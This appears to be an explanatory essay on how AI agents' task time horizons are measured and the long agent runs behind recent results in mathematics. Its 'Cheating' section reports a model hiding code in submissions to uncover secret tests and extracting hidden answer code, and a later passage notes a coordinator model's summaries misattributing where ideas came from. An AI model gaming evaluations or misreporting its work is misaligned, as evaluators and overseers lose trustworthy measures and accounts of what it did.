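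In May 2026, METR added an early figure for Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For a while, METR had to rely on other evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, it used only five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

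### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focused on skills that matter for AI research. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). It also includes some open-ended tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these.

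The length of the tasks that AI models can finish has continued to grow exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The 40-hour horizon agrees well with the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the reported pace, and the two models were released about seven months apart. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain. Even so, a model released in September had apparently reached the horizon that Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of the year.

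METR describes the growth as exponential partly because, in its 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models up to that March much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and later levels off, but rejected it because growth had shown no sign of slowing. With data only from the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling from the chart, but there could still be one.

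The longer tasks let METR see where a strong model begins to fail, but they also make it harder to measure how long humans take. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Proper timings would be very expensive, because four attempts at a task that takes a working month would use 668 hours of skilled work, and some would probably fail.

METR could easily make long tasks by joining short ones together, but the results would be meaningless because they would depend entirely on the pass mark. Suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour mathematics problems, and METR gave it a thousand of them as a single 1,000-hour task. The agent would get about 800 right, so it would almost certainly pass if the pass mark were 700 and fail if it were 900.

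METR counts only work that people could not easily split up. Many real projects can be split up only in part. For example, several people could convert a large program to another programming language by working on different files at the same time, but they would all have to agree on how the files fit together. Someone has to decide how much of such a project counts as one task, and for a project of several months that decision could greatly change the task's length.

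### Errors in the task lengths

If METR gets the task lengths wrong, it also gets the horizons wrong, but not necessarily the trend. If every task took twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would be twice as long, but the time between doublings would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, used METR's data to test how much uncertainty about task lengths affects the results. METR treats each task length as exact, even when it is based on a few people's times or an expert's guess. Accounting for that uncertainty made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be 5 or 28 hours instead of 12. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version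 of the analysis.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. In the earlier example, three engineers finished in one, two and four hours and the fourth gave up. If the fourth had given up after eight hours, counting those hours would raise the geometric mean from 2 hours to 2.8. Even that would be too low, because the engineer still had not finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

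Models' time horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest experts. Those experts would have finished sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have, so METR would have underestimated how long the hardest tasks take. This would affect newer models most, because their horizons depend mostly on long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check for this without more data and has asked METR for it.

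The experts' lack of context is a bigger problem when comparing an agent with an employee. They approach each task as a new employee or freelancer would, without knowing the code or what colleagues have already tried. METR says this probably makes its task lengths too long, but argues that tasks have to be self-contained to be fair to both people and agents. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a newcomer could do in two hours.

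Suppose a repair takes a newcomer five hours and the engineer who wrote the program one hour. An agent with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of doing the repair, which would save that engineer an hour. If the same ratio held for all tasks, an agent's horizon measured in employees' time would be a fifth of METR's figure, and it would reach any given length about eight months later at the recent pace. But the ratio may be smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer who spends a month on a program will know it well after the first week or two.

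### Cheating

An agent can also pass METR's tests without doing the work. METR counts it as cheating to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a method that the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated attempts to cheat.

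How METR scores cheating can greatly change the measured time horizon. Suppose an agent passes 60 out of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and 15 of those passes involve cheating. Its success rate is 60% if METR counts the cheating as success, 45% if METR counts it as failure, and 53% (45 out of 85) if METR drops those attempts. On the example curve, counting cheating as success gives a horizon 1.8 times as long as counting it as failure.

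No rule for scoring attempts in which an agent cheated is clearly right. The agent might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. But agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, in which case dropping those attempts would overstate their ability. METR searches for suspicious attempts using language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the ones it finds. If a model got better at hiding its cheating, the cheating could still lengthen its measured time horizon.

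### Code that passes tests but is not good enough to use

Agents can also produce poor work without cheating. In 2025 METR compared automatic tests with human review and found that much of the agents' working code was not good enough to merge into a project's main program without changes. METR says that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. On SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which models fix reported problems in real software, maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or did not follow the project's conventions.

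Rejecting half of an agent's successes would shorten its horizon by much more than half. The agent in the example passes the tests on 80% of one-hour tasks, so maintainers would accept its work on 40%. It would pass on 98% of five-minute tasks, and maintainers would accept its work on 49%. They would never accept more than half, however short the task, so the agent would have no 50% horizon. In practice, maintainers probably reject very simple changes less often, so the agent would have a 50% horizon at some short task length.

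This comparison slightly understates what the agents can do. Maintainers often ask people to improve their changes too, and some of the rejected work may have needed only better formatting or another test. An agent that can read a reviewer's comments and revise its code might get it accepted on the second attempt. But someone still has to write those comments, and for a company with hundreds of agents, the time people spend reviewing may matter more than the length of task an agent can finish.

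### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Data from AI companies show how large the combined effect of these problems might be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their agents' work for their own staff. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from their Epoch index scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

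Part of the gap might come from impossible tasks. Suppose 15% of the requests that staff give an agent can't be completed, perhaps because the agent lacks a password or the request contains a mistake. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the example curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from four hours to 2.8. Critics of Naam's comparison have raised this problem, which affects the 80% success rate he chose far more than it would affect 50%.

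But a large gap remains at the 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on that work. Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks is a working week, around 16 times as long. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original suite.

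METR has long said that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can check. In 2025 it found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. It also warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and adding harder kinds of task to its suite.

METR has measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If work inside AI companies follows the same pattern, a 16-fold gap is a delay of four doublings, or a little over 14 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If he is right, the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly, and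 forecasts that use 3.6 months will be increasingly wrong. But the trend predicts only about one doubling in those four months, so a few unusually hard assignments in October could account for much of the shortfall.

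## Whether errors pile up over a long run

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, both in METR's tests and in the AI companies' own work. One possible explanation is that an agent can go wrong at any step and can't undo its mistakes. If so, a long enough run will almost certainly fail, which would put a hard limit on autonomous work. LeCun made this argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In an autoregressive model, each new token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake could spoil everything that follows.

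### How small errors multiply

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps right with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, the agent completes 10 steps without a mistake in 90% of runs, 100 steps in 37%, and 1,000 steps in about one run in 23,000.

The agent succeeds in half of its runs at the length *n* where *p*ⁿ = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which it succeeds in 80% of runs.

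| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Optimists can point out that, by the same arithmetic, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step makes runs ten times as long, though it would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. An agent has to halve its error rate to double the length of its runs, which takes a gain of half a percentage point at 99% accuracy but only a twentieth of a point at 99.9%. Time horizons could therefore keep growing exponentially even as the gains in accuracy per step became too small to notice.

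Both arguments assume that the chance of error is the same at every step and that a single error ruins the run.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of error stays the same, using a task so simple that a small model can do it. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any error is a failure to carry out simple instructions.

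All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but accuracy fell as the run went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have had to get about one turn in 20 wrong to fail that often, more than it did at the start.

The two likely causes were the growing amount of text and the models' earlier mistakes, which might have been leading them into new ones. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put in more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because models learn to predict likely text, and text full of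 mistakes is likely to continue with another.

Larger models handled long text much better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble after 100 turns of correct answers. But each error still made the next one more likely, so LeCun's formula underestimated how many errors these models would make.

But the effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason, while asking those models to check their own work helped only partly. Compaction might have a similar benefit in long runs, since it replaces a record of failed attempts with a summary. But if the summary includes a false conclusion, the model might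 no longer have the evidence against it.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 words together with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's one in about 540.

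Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, which involves choosing what to do and often allows several good plans. The test also counts a run as a failure after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it, so it leaves out the most important thing a real agent can do about an error.

### Repairing mistakes

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 90% of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave lasting damage, so the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps without any, compared with 69 steps if it repaired nothing. If each repair takes five extra steps, the whole run gets only about 5% longer. Learning to repair 90% of its mistakes therefore helps the agent about as much as learning to make 90% fewer.

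Long runs are possible only if most of a model's mistakes are harmless or repairable. Brown gives the example of models that were still improving after 100 million tokens. If a single bad token could ruin a run of that length, an agent would need to average no more than one per 144 million tokens to have even odds of finishing, but models make mistakes far more often than that.

Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat an action that had already failed. The newer models still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

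That weakness matters because an agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. Suppose it makes mistakes on 1% of steps, and 80% of those mistakes cause something obvious, such as a crash, which it always repairs. If the other 20% go unnoticed, 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and a run of 346 steps has about even odds of avoiding any. Getting better at fixing crashes would not improve those odds, because the agent already fixes every crash. It would have to make fewer mistakes or find a way to notice the rest.

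### Ord's half-life

Steps are hard to count in real work, because writing a function could count as one step or fifty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a person would need, as METR does, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, just as a radioactive substance decays over time. An agent with a half-life of *T* would complete a task of length *t* with probability 0.5 to the power *t*/*T*, so *T* is its 50% horizon.

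Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is why an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't reach a 16-hour horizon by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on one stretch of work succeeds 51% of the time on three such stretches in a row, so its 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon should be about a seventh of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

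On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noisy data. He thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

Later models fit less well. METR's estimates on Time Horizon 1.1 include these, in minutes:

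| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from Ord's formula | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio of METR's horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 19 | 10 | 0.17 |
| o3 | 121 | 39 | 24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 69 | 32 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 103 | 42 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 231 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 350 | 113 | 90 | 0.26 |

All six ratios are below 0.32. These agents succeed less often on short tasks than they would with a half-life, but their success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. With a half-life of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would succeed on 93% of tasks that take 1 hour 10 minutes, but METR's figure is 80%. On 24-hour tasks, it would succeed 25% of the time, but METR's curve gives about 40%.

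Some of this difference may come from how METR fits its curves. METR reads both horizons from the same curve, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it and push the two horizons apart. METR (2026) tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to more than 0.22.

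Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be 0.30, almost what Ord predicted. Errors in the task lengths probably also push the horizons apart. The low ratios are therefore weaker evidence against a half-life than they appear, though it would be surprising if flaws in the fitting explained all of them.

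### Do agents get safer as they go?

Hamilton (2026) offered a more hopeful explanation, based on an analogy with whales, and wondered whether AI agents might become less likely to fail as a task goes on. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of repairing or suppressing errors.

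He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ). The number λ sets the time scale, and κ sets how the risk of failure per minute changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's half-life model. It falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. At κ = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, the same ratio as GPT-5's.

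Every model had a κ below 1, and the leading ones were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. People had a κ of about 0.37. The people METR tested succeeded on roughly half of the tasks that took about an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Hamilton took this to suggest that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, and that the same is true of agents to a lesser degree.

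In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his assumption of constant risk because of these results. He noted that κ had stayed near 0.6 over several years of progress, while the overall level of risk had fallen greatly.

A curve can have this shape, however, even if agents never get safer during a task. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his original paper that some tasks may simply be easier per minute than others. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour:

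| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% |

The risk of failure per minute is constant within every task. Yet the overall success rate falls only from 36% at eight hours to 25% at 16 hours, whereas it would fall to 13% if all tasks had the same half-life. The decline is slower because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. A reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to recover from its mistakes.

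METR's results look like a mixture of this kind, since GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. The steadiness of κ also suggests that it reflects the mix of tasks. Newer models are better at repairing mistakes, so κ should have fallen if it measured repair. People's lower κ is harder to explain by the mix of tasks, because they worked on tasks from the same suite. But METR's human results combine people of different ability, which flattens a curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

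### Running the same task twice

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure rises during a task. Any curve of the kind METR uses could come from agents whose risk rises, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Many of these curves, including those for most of the leading models on the newer suite, could also come from agents whose risk stays constant or falls.

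Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. If the risk is constant, getting through a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as getting through a two-hour task once. The agent in the table succeeds twice in a row on 58% of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate in a single run on two-hour tasks. If the risk fell as agents worked, the two-hour task would be easier than two one-hour tasks, because its second hour would be safer than its first. If the risk rose, the two-hour task would be harder.

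Zhao looked for the task length at which an agent's success rate equals its chance of completing a shorter task twice in a row. If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, that length is twice the shorter one. It is more than twice if the risk falls and less than twice if the risk rises. In METR's newer data, it was about 1.6 times for the median model. No model's 95% confidence interval was entirely above 2, so Zhao found no sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the interval was entirely below 2, which is consistent with mistakes compounding.

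Zhao's results do not establish that errors compound. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that two runs of one task are independent. A shared cause, such as a fault in the test computers, would make runs succeed or fail together, which could look like rising risk. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing runs that METR had started at different times, which was possible for only five of the ten leading models in the newer data. For three of those five, the interval was still below 2. But when Zhao used all runs of the tasks with measured human times and excluded other tasks, Zhao found no clear evidence of rising risk for any of the ten leading models.

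The method also treats a two-hour task as the first two hours of a longer one. If long tasks require ideas that short ones don't, an agent could fail at them more often without mistakes piling up. METR never runs the same task at several lengths, so its data can't separate the effect of accumulated mistakes from the effect of new ideas.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied task length, with 10,664 runs on program-generated tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results best fit LeCun's formula, a geometric decline in which each added step removes the same share of the remaining successes. In the other eight, the success rate held up and then dropped sharply. Some strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then began to fail, so their results on shorter tasks did little to predict this.

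The kind of task mattered nearly as much as the model. Success declined most slowly on the "refchain" family of tasks, faster on "ledger" and fastest on "cipher", and this order was similar for most models. An agent's error rate on one kind of work may therefore be a poor predictor of how long it can keep going on another.

### Reliability and unnoticed mistakes

An agent's chance of success can decline geometrically and still allow very long runs. The rate of decline depends on the chance that a step leaves damage the agent never fixes, so the formula can also apply to agents that repair most of their mistakes. If that chance is one in a million, the formula gives a 50% chance of completing about 693,000 steps without such damage. LeCun was right that any constant risk will eventually end a run, but how soon depends on the size of the risk. Companies have been lengthening runs by reducing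 that risk, and the formula sets no lower limit on it.

The objection is stronger when people need an agent to succeed almost every time. If an agent's chance of success has a half-life, the agent needs a 50% horizon of 69 working years to complete year-long projects 99% of the time. Getting there takes 6.1 doublings beyond the point where it has even odds on those projects, or 22 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. With Hamilton's curve and a κ of 0.6, it takes 10.2 doublings beyond that point, or just over three years. We can't tell from METR's data which curve is closer to the truth. According to Ord, a Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, though the two fit the measurements about equally well. An agent could therefore reach even odds on year-long work several years before anyone could safely leave it to do that work alone.

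A longer horizon on tasks with automatic tests may also overstate how well an agent will do without them. When code crashes, the agent learns that something is wrong and can try again. But if it misunderstands the question at the start of a month-long market study, it may get no error message. It could then carry out every later step perfectly and deliver a report that answers the wrong question.

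## What long runs have produced in mathematics and software

A mistake in a mathematical proof is easier to catch than one in a market study. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted, but the statement is usually short even when the proof is very long. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether long runs produce superhuman results, because capable people have failed to solve them for decades and an AI system's solution can be checked reliably.

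### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

The recent series of famous results began on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the conjecture as the first somewhat famous problem a language model had resolved.

The problem is to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size raises the number to 268, because points that were five units apart are now one unit apart, and the original grid had more pairs five units apart than one unit apart. Points in those pairs are either five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart one way and four the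 other. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a well-chosen grid. OpenAI's model disproved this in a single chain of thought, without a team of agents. This is the clearest example in the series of one model reasoning its way to something that people had missed, in this case for 80 years.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one set of coordinates into another. It held that if the Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the formulas, is a nonzero constant, then other polynomial formulas can always reverse the change. A single counterexample refutes it, and anyone with algebra software can check that counterexample,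 however long it took to find.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI used a team of agents, and far more computing, for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allowed a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations would no longer describe one. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

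OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a still fluid moving. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches out and speeds up without limit, although its total energy remains finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel almost exactly, so that the force stayed smooth despite the unlimited speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof an AI model had yet found, by a significant margin.

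The run began on 1 September and took 88 hours. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

People at OpenAI made several important decisions. They chose the problems and told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it does not. Meanwhile, a separate team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), which the Euler equations describe, can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers had not expected this result, and it convinced them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising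 of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run, because the model was still being trained. Some of the later progress may therefore have come from a better model rather than more time.

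OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The model was internal and had no public price, so the real cost could be quite different. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

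### The rival project and the rumour

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that the Euler equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing breakdowns of this kind.

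On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and launched their run the same day. They later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had not solved Navier–Stokes. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI contacted the two and offered a joint announcement. Willison reports that OpenAI also offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

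Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started only after hearing about his work. He also asked whether its model had learned from his Codex sessions, into which he and Alpöge had put all their drafts. OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and says he received no answer. In its public account, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ greatly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

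Axios describes the dispute as a test of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute also affects how much credit the agents should get for independent work. If the model had learned from the drafts in training, it would have started with a year of specialists' work on a closely related problem. OpenAI proved a different Euler result, which is evidence against simple copying but not against a more general influence.

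The rumour also helped with choosing a problem, even though it was wrong about Navier–Stokes. A research group cannot spend millions of dollars on every famous problem, and believing that someone else has just solved one is a good reason to try it now. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched bug can be enough to prompt someone to send agents looking for it.

### The October release

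On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results at once. Williams reports 706 and says mathematicians call the event "The Drop". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, perhaps because it groups related results. Either number is remarkable, but neither gives a success rate, which also depends on how many problems the system tried and failed to solve.

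The best-known result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis about how evenly prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, an error of 130. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a million is 1,000. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes this as the best possible limit on the error.

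The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function's important zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that every one of those real parts is exactly ½. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that they are all at least some fixed distance below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker version.

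Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof, were among the number theorists who worked through it. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new concepts, but this one connected existing ones in unexpected ways. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Within two weeks, specialists understood the argument well enough to say where its ideas came from.

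### Claude's failed attempt in August

Anthropic had already given Claude the full Riemann hypothesis to work on. Anthropic's record of the session describes a single 54-hour conversation, over three calendar days, between one person and a coordinating model. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It sent each sub-agent a written brief with a target, a list of earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the outcome.

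The brief also called for a control case, a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that seemed to prove the hypothesis for that function too had to contain a mistake, so the agents could reject some bad ideas quickly without writing each one in Lean. In two places, the coordinator's later summaries of the session did not match the logs about where an idea had come from.

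Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it improved a related bound on the share of zeros that obey it. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 sub-agents to vet its approaches. The people in charge did little more than encourage it with messages such as "keep going". The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for these approaches to lead to a full proof. Even a bound of 100% would not be enough, because there are infinitely many zeros and a few could still be exceptions. Similarly, the share of whole numbers that are not perfect squares approaches 100% as one counts higher, even though there are infinitely many squares.

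Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked out how the result related to earlier research, while another staff member worked with Claude on a Lean version. Claude needed little help with the mathematics during the run, but specialists still had to determine what it had achieved.

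### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version, which covers a larger family of functions. The same day, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

Alpöge took a much larger part in the Riemann proof than the people who had encouraged Claude in August. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of which was already new and surprising. He then guided the work to the right setting for the full problem, and from there Claude "far outpaced" him.

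Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. The proof derives from an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed using a long chain of operations called theta lifts, with each link replacing one unit of multiplicity. It also proposed making the chain's length the square root of the length of the sum under study, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would use a chain of a thousand. Alpöge says there were tens of suggestions like this one.

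The letter's timeline covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement about a related technique on 6 October to the proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. A specialist was directing the project, so this is not the length of an autonomous run. The project started from OpenAI's announcement, which means it built on a result from a rival company's AI.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no ordinary paper. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking it at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all the files and confirmed that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He then rechecked every file with Lean's kernel, and checked everything the theorems depend on with a second, independently written kernel. All the checks passed, and other mathematicians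 got the same result on their own computers.

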